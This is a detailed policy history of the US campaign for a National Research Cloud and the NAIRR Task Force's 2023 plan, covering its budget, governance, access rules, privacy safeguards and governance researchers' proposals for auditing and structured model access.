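# Public Computing Power for AI Research and the Governance of Compute, 2020–2023: The US National AI Research Resource and the UK Future of Compute Review

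## The campaign for a National Research Cloud, 2019–2021

In late 2019 Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, co-directors of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), began asking the US government to give university researchers the computing power and data that large AI companies already had. They called the scheme a National Research Cloud. A little over a year later Congress passed a law that set up a committee to plan the cloud but did not fund any computers.

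### From a letter to a statute

In Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020), posted on 28 March, Li and Etchemendy wrote that federal money had paid for the university research behind the laser, the internet and GPS, and that AI grew out of the same system. But academics, they said, now lacked the computing power, or "compute", and large datasets that advanced AI work required. Their example was Meena, a chatbot that had cost Google nearly $1.5 million in compute to train. The cloud would offer academics affordable high-end computing, government-held data in a secure environment, and expert help in using both. As a first step they asked only for a task force from academia, government and industry, although HAI had already urged the government to raise its AI investment to $12 billion a year for a decade, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research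 cloud bill in Congress* (2020).

The presidents and provosts of 22 universities signed a joint letter in support, but accounts differ on when it was released. Li and Etchemendy wrote in March 2020 that they were holding it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), Stanford's later detailed plan, gives March 2020 as the letter's publication date. VentureBeat reported that the universities had sent it to President Trump and Congress in 2019. It was in circulation during 2020, because William Crumpler, a research assistant at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described its contents that year in *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*.

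The idea came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as well as from Stanford. In March 2020 the NSCAI, a federal advisory body led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended a "national AI research resource infrastructure" to Congress and pointed to China's momentum in research. Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020) traced the resulting bill partly to that recommendation. The commission and Stanford's institute wanted the same machines for somewhat different reasons.

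On 4 June 2020 Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced the bill in the Senate, and Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced it in the House. The House text, the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, defined the resource as a system giving "researchers and students across scientific fields" access to compute, together with AI-ready datasets, educational tools and user support. The heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair a task force of twelve experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The task force would have six months from the last appointment to deliver an interim report and three more months for the final one.

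At the end of June, more than 20 companies, universities and nonprofits backed the proposed research cloud. The companies included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia, most of which sell cloud computing or the chips it runs on. Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI also backed it, as did OpenAI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative*. Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, spoke of giving academics "the cloud computing resources necessary for experiments at scale". The companies had an obvious commercial interest in a government programme that might buy their services.

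On 1 July the House Armed Services Committee gave the bill a faster route to passage by adopting it as part of an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act. It became law on 1 January 2021 as section 5106 of that act, in the part called the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which is now in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) chapter. The two agencies announced the task force on 10 June 2021, with Li among its members. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) described its job as drawing up a road map for wider access to tools that would spur "AI innovation and economic prosperity nationwide".

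### Four arguments for the cloud

The campaigners ran several arguments together, and the arguments don't all call for the same cloud.

One concern was that AI researchers were leaving universities for industry. Ho and colleagues report that new AI PhDs were about as likely to enter academia as industry in 2011, but that ten years later two-thirds went to industry and under a quarter to academia. Crumpler worried that departing professors would leave the next generation without teachers. Access to compute is plausibly part of the explanation, but Ho and colleagues also note that industry salaries far exceed academic ones, which a research cloud would not change. The PhD figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

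A second argument concerned basic research, meaning work with no product in view. Ho and colleagues cited an OpenAI analysis of 15 well-known AI results from 2012 to 2018. Companies produced eleven of them and universities four, and all eight results from 2015 onwards came from companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI compiled the list to show how much compute had mattered, so it would tend to favour work in which companies have an advantage. Ho and colleagues accept that academics continued to make important contributions on problems that need less compute. Their spending comparison is similarly flawed. They compare the $973 million federal budget for non-defence AI research in 2020 with $80 billion of research spending by five technology companies in 2018, but the second figure covers all research, not just AI. A fairer measure of the gap is their estimate that AlphaGo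 Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, cost more than $25 million to train, when the whole Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon had an annual budget of $90 million.

The third reason, and the one with the most popular appeal, was wider participation. Etchemendy told Axios in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* that an academic at a college in Kansas, for example, had no means of doing such work. He was describing a gap among universities as well as between universities and companies. Ho and colleagues cite a count in which large technology firms and the 50 top-ranked universities published five times as many papers per AI conference as universities ranked between 200 and 500. Most of the letter's 22 signatories were on the advantaged side of this gap.

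These last two arguments conflict when the amount of compute is fixed. Bringing universities back to the frontier means giving very large allocations to a few strong groups, while serving colleges like Etchemendy's Kansas example means spreading modest allocations over thousands of people.

The fourth argument was competition with other countries. When Nextgov asked Portman what had prompted the bill, he first cited "China and their advancements", then the Senate AI Caucus's concern about American leadership and requests from constituents. Eshoo called the effort critical for "our economy and national security".

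None of the four was about AI risk, meaning accidents, dangerous misuse or loss of control over capable systems. Li and Etchemendy's post mentioned "human-centric uses" and shared benefits, but the danger they described was that the United States would fall behind and academics would be shut out. The House bill required the task force's plan to include nine items, among them assessments of privacy and civil liberties and of security for the resource "and its research". That last phrase could be read to cover hazardous projects, but the bill paired it with a framework for access controls, which suggests the drafters were thinking of who could get into the system and its data.

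By October 2021, the case for a national research cloud included helping academics study AI's harms. Ho and colleagues acknowledge critics who think AI is too risky for further investment, given its record of bias and unintended consequences. They reply that public compute would allow independent research into those harms and audits of large models. They also write that an academic audit would not amount to a legal requirement for fairness or accountability, and that the cloud would be neither an antitrust tool nor a certification body.

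### Competition, at home and abroad

Crumpler made the competitive case most fully. He cited an estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's law, the long-run rate at which chips grow denser, would have given about a sevenfold increase. He argued that falling cloud prices could not offset this growth, so only the largest companies would be able to afford leading work. His example was OpenAI, which had opened a for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft after concluding that it could not otherwise compete with Google. He expected university labs to lose staff and give up long-term, speculative research, which would deprive the country of a source of many of its technologies.

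From this he concluded that compute would become "as important a factor as talent or data" in national competitiveness. He added that China's government was already concentrating on AI chips and high-performance computing. He proposed that the United States set up the cloud and let university labs draw on the country's strength in cloud services, but he did not propose limiting anyone else's compute.

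His premise still supports such limits. If a country's standing in AI depends on how much compute it has relative to a rival, it can widen the gap by providing compute to more researchers at home or by slowing the rival's supply. A government that cares mainly about the gap has reason to do both.

NSCAI's final report of 2021 recommended both a domestic research infrastructure to widen access to compute and data, and export controls on sensitive technologies. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* describes a $40 billion investment to "expand and democratize" AI research and a goal of staying two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing. According to NSCAI's *Technology Protection* chapter, export controls should slow competitors' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies. The commission asked the United States,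 the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a policy of presumptive denial for exports to China of high-end lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips.

Wider access to computing at home adds to a national lead only to the extent that the lead lies in machines and trained people, which stay in the country. It adds much less if the lead lies in research results, because university researchers publish, and a rival can read a published method as easily as an American college can. Ho and colleagues even suggest that the cloud's operators consider requiring users to share their results under an open licence. NSCAI recognised part of this problem and warned that over-protection could stifle innovation and harm American competitiveness.

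The competitive argument also leads to oversight of exports rather than of domestic use. The lithography controls distinguish buyers by country and place no condition on what an American researcher does with a large allocation of compute. NSCAI did address use in one case, recommending end-use controls and reporting requirements to prevent high-end American AI chips from being used in human rights violations, but these too applied to exports. A policymaker persuaded by competition alone would want compute to reach American laboratories quickly and would tend to see domestic review as a delay.

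### The 2021 blueprint

Ho, King, Russell Wald and Christopher Wan developed their plan from a Stanford Law School course in which law, business and engineering students worked on the cloud's design. They published it in October 2021, while the task force was at work. Stanford had a stake in the proposal. The university had lobbied for the act, Wald had organised the coalition behind it, and HAI received money and cloud computing from AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four disclose all this and state that no donor was involved in the research.

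They also list the outsiders they consulted. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic appears among the guest lecturers and interviewees, the reviewers of the full paper, and the participants in a feedback session on 5 August 2021, which Miles Brundage of OpenAI also attended. Clark therefore knew the plan in detail and had a chance to comment on it. The lists don't show what he advised or whether the authors followed it, and they aren't evidence that Anthropic endorsed the plan.

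Ho and colleagues recommend starting with "principal investigators", the researchers (most of them faculty) whom a university certifies to lead funded projects. Federal agencies already use this test for grants, so no new process would be needed. Limiting access to AI specialists would have favoured the few universities where they work and excluded biologists or historians who wanted to apply AI. The United States has nearly 20 million college students, too many to admit directly, so they would get access through a professor's project. Ho and colleagues also exclude start-ups, because the country has over 31 million small businesses and larger firms could set up subsidiaries to qualify. Nor did they think commercial development was the part of the system that was failing. Nonprofits such as investigative newsrooms might be admitted later, and federal agencies could earn compute by contributing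 data they had not previously released.

Every eligible researcher would receive a base allocation without competing for it, and those who needed more would apply through merit review. The model was Compute Canada, a national academic computing service, which gives all faculty investigators a default share and grants extra capacity to about 15 percent of them. In 2021, 80 volunteer reviewers assessed its 651 applications for extra capacity in five months. NSF's peer review of grants, by contrast, requires nearly 240,000 reviews a year. The base allocation would widen participation and the competition for larger shares would support basic research, which is a sensible way to handle the conflict between those aims. How the cloud would divide its capacity between the two depends on the size of the base allocation, which the proposal leaves to a further study of demand.

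### Renting or building

The biggest decision was whether the government should rent capacity from commercial cloud companies or build its own machines. Ho and colleagues compared the two options using as an example Summit, a supercomputer IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

Summit contains 27,648 Nvidia V100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training. The estimate of its cost starts with the maximums in the Department of Energy's 2014 tender, $155 million for construction and $15 million for one-off engineering, and adds about $15 million for five years of maintenance. Interest brings the total to roughly $192 million. The rental estimate is for 3,456 AWS servers with eight of the same GPUs each, which gives the same number of chips. It is based on the cheapest public pricing plan, minus 10 percent because one major university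 had negotiated that discount, with a three-year price extended to five years.

If the servers ran constantly, renting would cost 7.5 times as much as Summit, or about $1.4 billion, even after a 10 percent discount. The list price is 8.3 times Summit's cost, so by the paper's calculation the government would need a discount of 88 percent to break even. The paper's second model assumed fluctuating demand, with the servers at peak use for 8.4 hours a day, five days a week, and at zero otherwise. Renting then cost 2.8 times as much as Summit, or around $540 million, and the same arithmetic gives a break-even discount of about 68 percent. This second case favours the cloud companies, because 42 hours of peak use is only a quarter of the week, and a shared academic machine with a queue of waiting jobs would normally be much busier.

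The main weakness is in the estimate of Summit's cost. The $192 million includes maintenance but, by the paper's own account, may omit other running costs. According to the same chapter, the Oak Ridge computing facility requested $225 million to operate all its systems in 2021 alone, which would come to $1.1 billion over five years. Charging the whole sum to Summit would be unfair, since it covers other machines, but doing so would nearly erase the cost advantage of building under constant use and reverse it under fluctuating use. The true multiple depends on Summit's share of that budget, so 7.5 is better read as a ceiling than as a central estimate.

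Other comparisons that Ho and colleagues collected point the same way on direction, with a wide spread in size:

| Comparison | Own machines | Commercial cloud | Cloud cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit against AWS, constant use, five years | $192 million | about $1.4 billion | 7.5 |
| Summit against AWS, fluctuating use, five years | $192 million | about $540 million | 2.8 |
| Virginia Tech, five years | $15.5 million | $136.3 million | 8.8 |
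| Indiana University, against a three-year AWS reservation | $10.1 million | $24.9 million | 2.5 |
| Purdue University, five years | not given | not given | 2.7 to 5.5, by provider |
| Compute Canada | not given | not given | 4 to 10 |

Compute Canada's range is the most useful check, because its staff counted the cost of both owning and operating their clusters. They also found commercial storage 40 times as expensive as their own. Together, the comparisons are strong evidence that a well-used public machine is between two and ten times cheaper.

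Commercial cloud services could start almost at once, while a new supercomputer takes about two years to build after the government has chosen a contractor. Researchers already knew the commercial software, and nobody had shown that a public system could be as easy to use on this scale. Cloud companies also add newer chips as they appear, a benefit that a price comparison based on identical hardware leaves out. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend that the government begin by paying for commercial cloud credits through an expanded CloudBank, an NSF programme, while funding a pilot of a publicly owned machine. Starting with rented capacity would benefit HAI's cloud donors, although the cost finding goes against their interests. Ho and colleagues also point out that even for a public machine, the government would have to buy chips from a concentrated industry.

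### Data tiers and ethics review

Ho and colleagues gave more space to data than to compute because they thought the cloud's unique contribution would be government records. Researchers at the time negotiated with agencies one by one, often through personal contacts, and usually got no data.

They propose tiers of access based on the sensitivity of the data, using the risk levels of FedRAMP, the federal security scheme for cloud services. A provider must meet 125 security requirements to hold low-risk data, 325 for moderate-risk data such as personally identifiable information, and 421 for high-risk data such as health or law-enforcement records. Any registered investigator could use the low-risk datasets freely. For the rest, researchers would apply for each project and need approval from a representative of the agency that owned the data. The higher tiers might also require citizenship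 or a security clearance. Researchers who broke the terms could be moved down a tier, lose all access or be prosecuted. The cloud would start with data such as satellite images and weather records, and leave tax and veterans' health records for later. The proposal also notes that tiers can shift, because combining two harmless datasets may identify the people in them, and a trained model may leak its training data.

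The ethics review rule proposed by Ho and colleagues comes closer to oversight of AI development itself. Researchers on the base allocation would face no check in advance, but the cloud's operators could withdraw access afterwards if a project "manifestly and seriously" violated ethical standards. Ho and colleagues set this high bar because they did not want government officials steering academic research. Anyone who asked for restricted data or for compute above the base allocation would have to submit an ethics impact statement with the application. The size of the base allocation, which they had left open, would therefore have determined how much compute a researcher could request before having to submit a statement.

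## The NAIRR Task Force's plan of January 2023

On 24 January 2023 the task force that Congress had created two years earlier published its plan for the research cloud, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), as *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). The task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years to give American researchers and students compute, data, software and training through a single website. Nearly all of the plan is about widening access to these resources. Its safeguards cover privacy, civil rights and computer security, but hardly address what models trained on the system might be able to do.

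### The task force and its goals

The task force had twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations, as the statute required. Fei-Fei Li held one of the university seats. Two other members worked for potential suppliers. Andrew Moore was a vice president at Google Cloud, and Dan Stanzione ran the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing site. The plan would pay both commercial clouds and university centres.

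According to the White House, the members held 11 public meetings, spoke to 65 experts and made two formal requests for public comment. The first request, in July 2021, brought 84 responses. The second, on an interim report of May 2022, brought about two dozen, including one from Anthropic and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A listening session for the wider public in June 2022 was scheduled for two hours but ended after 55 minutes, when eight people had spoken. A majority of the members approved the final text on 13 January 2023, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President*.

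The NAIRR Task Force set four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It called them measurable and gave example measures. For innovation, an evaluator might count start-ups, patents and groundbreaking papers that came out of work on the NAIRR. For trustworthy AI, the examples were the number of ethics papers, auditing tools and training sessions, and the amount of money spent on ethics. All of these track activity, so an evaluator using only these measures could give the NAIRR full marks for trustworthiness in a year when one of its users released a harmful system.

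### Who would run it

American agencies already paid for research computing, each in its own way, and the task force worried that any one agency put in sole charge of the NAIRR would run it to serve its own mission. It borrowed a model from the large X-ray and neutron facilities that scientists in many fields share, where one agency looks after the core facility and others pay for the experimental stations around it.

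Under the task force's plan, a steering committee of deputy or assistant secretaries from the agencies with a stake in AI research would set the NAIRR's strategy. The director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office would chair it. One agency would act as the "administrative home", and most task force members wanted NSF in that role because it already funded computer science and shared research machines across the country. NSF would house a programme management office of eight to ten federal staff. That office would hire a non-governmental organisation or consortium as the operating entity, which would handle day-to-day work such as building the website, writing the rules, handling requests and helping users.

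Universities, national laboratories and companies would supply most of the computers as "resource providers". The operating entity would not own these machines but would link them so that a user could reach all of them with one login. The NAIRR Task Force called this arrangement federated. Four boards of six to eight people each would advise the operating entity on science, technology, ethics and users' needs.

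The proposed governance structure changed during drafting. The *NAIRR TF Interim Report 2022* (2022) proposed a board of governors above the operator. By October 2022, task force members were discussing a home agency paired with an interagency committee, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022). The final plan dropped the board of governors on the ground that two overseers might give the operator conflicting orders.

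Congress would fund the operating entity through NSF and would separately fund each participating agency for the machines and datasets it chose to sponsor. This spreads ownership of the project, which probably helps build support inside government, but it also makes the size of the NAIRR depend on several appropriations every year. Oversight would be harder too, because agencies would allocate part of the compute themselves, and a condition on large allocations would work only if all of them applied it.

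### Who could use it

The task force wanted the resource to serve three groups: researchers, teachers who bring AI tools into the classroom, and students. Users would have to be in the United States and belong to a university or college, a nonprofit, a federal, state, local or tribal agency, a federally funded research centre, or a small business with a federal research grant. These eligibility rules are broader than those in the Stanford blueprint of 2021, in which Ho and colleagues proposed admitting students only through a professor's project and excluding start-ups.

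Stanford HAI's *Feedback on the National Artificial Intelligence Research Task Force's Interim Report* (2022) advised restricting access to researchers at American higher education institutions for the first three years of a pilot. The task force kept small businesses eligible, but said that the allocation process should put academic research first.

The NAIRR Task Force's plan counted small businesses with federal grants among the NAIRR's primary users. Researchers at companies without such grants could use it only at limited levels and for research in the public interest. Russell Wald, the Stanford institute's policy director, wrongly described this limit in Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023) as applying to federally funded small businesses. The draft law attached to the plan would also have waived a rule that often stops start-ups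 with venture capital from counting as small businesses, so a venture-backed AI company with a federal grant could have applied for public compute.

The operator would have to follow export controls and refuse access to sanctioned countries, institutions and people. Wald argued that because the United States had moved to deny an authoritarian government advanced technology through the CHIPS Act, it should logically give its own non-commercial researchers broad access to that technology. This repeats the competitive argument of 2020 and still places the controls at the border.

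### How a researcher would get compute

Suppose a biologist at a state university wants to train a model on microscope images. She first completes the required training and opens an account. She can then browse the catalogue and download a dataset or an existing model for free.

To try out her idea, she files a start-up request. The NAIRR Task Force suggested capping these requests at about $1,000 worth of computing time and storage, roughly what a class would use in a semester. On the form, she states who she is, whether she qualifies and what she plans to do. Staff at the operating entity answer within two weeks. The allocation normally lasts a year, after which she can renew it.

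If the idea works and the researcher wants more compute, she submits a research request that describes the project, its funding and the estimated compute it needs. Panels of other researchers meet every quarter to review these requests. They can accept hers, reject it, reduce the amount or assign her to a different machine. The operator caps the size and length of awards according to what it has available. Because AI workloads are hard to estimate in advance, she can also request a supplement later.

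A researcher may be able to get credits through a participating agency instead of the panel. Each agency would receive a quota of credits based on how much AI research it supports, what it contributes to the NAIRR and how many requests it gets. A researcher with a grant from the National Institutes of Health, for example, could receive credits with the grant. The operating entity would enforce the quotas, but each agency would choose its recipients. If there is spare capacity, researchers could buy extra time at cost, as could people who do not otherwise qualify.

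The 2021 blueprint had proposed giving every eligible researcher a base allocation without an application. The task force replaced this with the short form and the two-week check. It kept the idea that larger requests should get stricter review, but the extra questions concern scientific merit, funding and whether the applicant needs the hours. Ho and colleagues had wanted an ethics impact statement from anyone who requested more than the base allocation, but the task force did not ask applicants for one.

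### The $2.6 billion budget

The NAIRR Task Force budgeted for three things over six years:

| Item | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource providers | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion |

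The exact sum is $2.65 billion, which the task force gave as about $2.6 billion. The operating entity's usual annual budget of $60 million would include $15 million for training and user support, $10 million for the website and the links between machines, $5 million for looking after data, $15 million for technology development, and $15 million for advisory boards, governance and other costs. The first year would cost more because the website and data catalogue have to be set up.

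The $375 million a year for providers would fund a round of awards every two years. In each round, the agencies would commit $750 million to a new group of at least six providers, each of which would serve for six years. Three groups would then run side by side, with a third of the system coming up for replacement every two years. The task force expected a typical award to spend about 45 percent on acquiring machines and 55 percent on running them, so each round would pay for about $340 million of new hardware.

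No single award could exceed $200 million, or about $90 million of hardware by the same split. Summit, by comparison, had a construction ceiling of $155 million. The cap spreads the money among many sites but makes it harder to build one very large machine, which the task force also wanted.

The task force members based their $2.25 billion figure on what one unnamed agency had spent on advanced computing from 2016 to 2021. They adjusted that spending for unmet demand, which they described as an oversubscription of about 125 percent, without explaining whether researchers had asked for 1.25 or 2.25 times the available compute. By this calculation, the agency should have spent a little over $1 billion. Its machines had served about 19,000 people, working on projects with some $6 billion of federal research money. The adjusted spending comes to $53 million for every thousand users over six years,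 or $169 million for every $1 billion of research funding.

The task force then assumed that all federally funded AI researchers would use the NAIRR to some extent, that an average user would need about as much compute as a typical user of the older machines, and that the field would keep growing fast. It published no calculation that leads from the two ratios to its total of $2.25 billion, and the figures are hard to reconcile. At $53 million per thousand users, $2.25 billion would serve about 42,000 people. The plan mentions 150,000 users at full operation, which leaves $2,500 a year for each, against almost $9,000 in the historical comparison.

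Cheaper chips might close some of that gap. The task force worked in 2022 dollars and did not allow for inflation or falling GPU prices. Students who run a few exercises would also bring the average down. Still, the budget looks more like a judgement about what a serious national programme should cost than a forecast of demand. Wald, who supported it, told Stanford HAI that such an investment was difficult to quantify without scenarios for how many people would use the NAIRR.

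### How much compute

The capacity goals are in node-hours, here meaning hours on a server with four GPUs. The NAIRR would begin with 48 to 60 million node-hours and reach 140 to 180 million at full operation. The NAIRR Task Force gave no period for these totals, but the accompanying examples are annual. If the totals are also annual and the GPUs run continuously, the initial capacity would require about 22,000 to 27,000 GPUs, close to the number in Summit, and full capacity would require about 64,000 to 82,000. The actual computing power is uncertain because the task force did not specify a GPU model, and a new chip can do several times the work of one two generations older.

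The estimate of users behind these goals is also fairly rough. An analysis for the task force found about 405,000 researchers at American institutions who had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021, but only 14,600 with five or more. A system for 150,000 people would mostly serve students and scientists who use AI in other fields.

The provider budget divided by the capacity goal works out to roughly $2.10 to $2.70 per node-hour, and slightly less if some of the money goes to datasets and software. In Ho and colleagues' comparison of Summit with Amazon's cloud, four rented GPUs cost about $4.60 an hour under constant use. At that rate, $375 million a year would buy about 81 million node-hours, about half of the goal for full operation. So the plan only works if publicly owned machines do much of the computing or cloud companies give very deep discounts.

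The task force instead called for a mix of public and commercial machines and let the funding competitions determine the proportions. Wald thought this too vague. He told Stanford HAI that the NAIRR might have to rely on commercial clouds at first but should move towards federal machines, and cited his institute's finding of a sevenfold saving. Federal machines are also cheaper in the task force's own budget, but only by a factor of around two.

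The capacity goals also quantify the tradeoff between serving many people and letting a few work at the frontier. The NAIRR Task Force offered two ways to use the initial capacity. The resource could give 50,000 people 1,000 node-hours each, or it could give 25,000 people that amount and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. The second option moves 25 million node-hours from individual users to the teams. Split among 40 teams, that is 625,000 node-hours each, as much as 625 individual users would receive. The task force did not choose between the options.

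The plan gives the director of the operating entity a reserve of 5 to 10 percent of all resources to allocate at their discretion, for instance in an emergency like the COVID-19 pandemic. At full operation, the reserve would be 7 to 18 million node-hours, enough for 11 to 28 projects the size of GPT-3. The plan sets out no separate review for these awards.

The timetable also has a problem. The task force wanted the first users on the system within 21 months of launch, allowing a year to choose the operating entity and nine months for that entity to connect the first machines. It scheduled full capacity for near the end of year 2, but the first round of awards would supply only about a third of that capacity, and later rounds would follow at two-year intervals. Another part of the plan has steady operation beginning in the fourth year, which is more plausible. The task force added the option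 of a pilot on existing machines for researchers who could not wait.

### Privacy, rights and secure data

The main framework for the safeguards is the "Five Safes", a British scheme for letting researchers work with confidential records. Reviewers approve the project (safe projects). Users sign agreements and take training, and staff monitor their access (safe people). The work happens on a controlled platform (safe settings), with data protected against the re-identification of individuals (safe data). Staff check that nothing leaving the platform contains confidential information (safe outputs).

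The last check is meant to stop data leaks, so a model that could help someone write malicious software would pass as long as nobody could extract private records from it.

The NAIRR Task Force also divided the system into two zones. NAIRR-Open would have a simple login and serve classrooms and ordinary research. NAIRR-Secure would hold legally protected data, such as health records, in closed environments with stricter controls, run by a specialised provider. In October 2022 the members had compared this arrangement with one that had more access levels, according to the White House, and they left room to add more tiers later. A project's zone would depend on its data, so even a very large training run would belong in NAIRR-Open if it used public text.

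In its interim report, the NAIRR Task Force mentioned secure enclaves for people working with sensitive data "or algorithms", but the final description of NAIRR-Secure covers only sensitive information.

All users would have to complete training in privacy, civil rights and civil liberties before getting access, and repeat it every year. The operating entity would quarantine datasets with legal or ethical defects and keep an archive of retired datasets so that researchers could study their biases. It would also publish a register listing each project's participants, data, research questions, methods and expected results. The register would have been a good start for overseeing the use of public compute, but it would not list the amount of compute each project received, though the operator would already have that figure in its accounts.

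Of the plan's safeguards, the ethics advisory board pleased Stanford most. Wald told Stanford HAI that such a board could use compute as an incentive, with researchers getting the infrastructure in return for following good practice. This is one of the clearest statements from the campaign's side that wider access could support oversight. But the board in the plan is weaker than the one he described. Its members evaluate how grantees use AI and data, handle complaints and help write the criteria for reviewing proposals, but the plan gives them no power to stop a project. They report to the managers of the operating entity, must give them written guidance once a year and need to meet only twice a year.

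The NAIRR Task Force's interim report had proposed stronger ethics review than the final plan did. It called for a process to vet all research on the system, with outside reviewers, screening of proposals for "potential harms" and repeated long-term checks on results. The White House's *Readout of the Sixth National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Task Force* (2022) covers an April meeting, a month and a half before the interim report, at which members discussed how to encourage responsible research. In the final plan, the operating entity and the ethics board would develop criteria for judging proposals "from a privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties perspective", but the long-term checks on results were dropped. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at the Stanford institute, noticed this gap and wanted to know how anyone would review the NAIRR's outputs so that researchers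 did not build models that put privacy at risk.

### Rules on the models themselves

The plan, including the draft law at the end, contains no specific rule on dangerous capabilities in models that users train. It sets no training-run size that triggers a safety review, no test that a model must pass before release, and no requirement to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

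The NAIRR Task Force listed AI safety among the fields that public compute would help, noted growing concern about misuse, and wrote that responsibility for managing AI's risks extends to research and development. The ethics board would advise on "AI risks and blind spots". When writing its policies, the operating entity should also consider the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, neither of which is binding.

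Section 5605(b) of the draft law comes closest to a safety rule. It would oblige the NSF office to set requirements, review applications and audit research on several matters, including the "safety, and trustworthiness" of AI systems developed with NAIRR resources. Another clause calls for "increased scrutiny" of applications according to the value or type of the resources they request. Together, these clauses would have let officials demand more safety work from the people who got the most compute, which is close to what some governance researchers were proposing. But the draft does not define safety or specify what the office should look for, and in the plan itself, big requests get closer scrutiny for merit and need.

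One of the 40 teams with 625,000 node-hours for a large language model would have to convince a panel of the scientific value of its work, meet the privacy and civil rights criteria, take the yearly training and appear in the public register. If its training data were public, it would work in the open zone. Afterwards, under the task force's open-source principle, it should make mature, documented research products freely available. The plan makes exceptions for small businesses and protected data but not for models that would be dangerous if misused, so the default would have been to publish such a model.

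The task force's instructions explain much of this. Congress had asked about privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and security, and the members took security to mean control over who could access the system and its data. Under the draft law, NSF and its contractor would have had to decide whether "safety" meant anything more.

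## Governance researchers' proposals for public compute

Before the NAIRR task force finished its plan, several AI governance researchers advised it on how to oversee models trained with public compute. The task force adopted little of this advice. The researchers wanted academics to have more compute, partly because they thought it would help outsiders keep watch on AI companies. They also wanted conditions on the largest grants.

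### Checking what companies say

In April 2020, a few weeks after Li and Etchemendy published their call for a research cloud, Miles Brundage and colleagues asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* how a company could make claims about its AI systems that other people could verify. Among other measures, they recommended that governments pay for much more academic compute. They cited Li and Etchemendy, but their own reason was to let people with no financial stake in a system test it.

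Brundage and colleagues described four uses for the extra compute. Academics could build open-source alternatives to commercial systems, run automated tests that search a complex system for failures, repeat a training run to see whether it needed as much compute as the developer had reported, or examine commercial models more closely. An outsider can test a model remotely with very little compute by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. But Brundage and colleagues thought that a researcher with a local copy could work more easily and might find faults that remote tests miss. Running a local copy could take more compute, because some language models were already too large for one computer.

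Wider access to computing power can itself be a kind of oversight, because if only the developer can afford to run a test, everyone else has to take its word for the result. Companies did donate computing time to universities, but Brundage and colleagues did not think this would last, because the programmes depended on the donors' commercial fortunes. It would also be awkward for researchers to rely on a company for the means to test its products.

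Brundage and colleagues also asked AI labs to account in great detail for the compute used in at least one project. An auditor with these figures might notice that a company had far more computing power than it said it had used, and ask how it had used the rest. The proposal was an early example of compute governance, the use of computing power to observe, direct or restrict AI development.

Brundage and colleagues made only modest claims about what verification could achieve. A narrow claim, such as a score on one safety test, is easier to verify than the claim that a system is safe. Nobody may bother to check, and a company that makes a false claim may suffer no consequences if the people it harms have little political power. They concluded that regulation would also be necessary.

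Another, more practical problem is that testers need access to the model as well as compute. A university with its own supercomputer can't examine a local copy of a model if the owner won't release one. Training a similar model costs millions of dollars and still produces a different model.

### Access to models through an interface

In *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (April 2022), Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) predicted that developers would increasingly refuse to let others download their most capable models, both to make money from them and to prevent misuse. People would instead use the models through an application programming interface (API), which passes requests to a model on its owner's computers and returns the results. GPT-3 already worked this way, and dozens of research papers had used it. They therefore proposed that the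 NAIRR offer "structured access", which lets people use or study a model through a controlled interface without getting a copy of it.

Governance researchers proposed that the NAIRR run a platform for pre-trained models, which can be adapted to particular tasks without repeating the expensive stage of training. Some models would run on NAIRR machines and others on their developers' own. Researchers should be able to compare the outputs of several models, study their inner workings and fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on a specialised dataset. They could use their NAIRR compute budgets for this work even when a company hosted the model. The NAIRR would also look for ways to persuade developers to take part.

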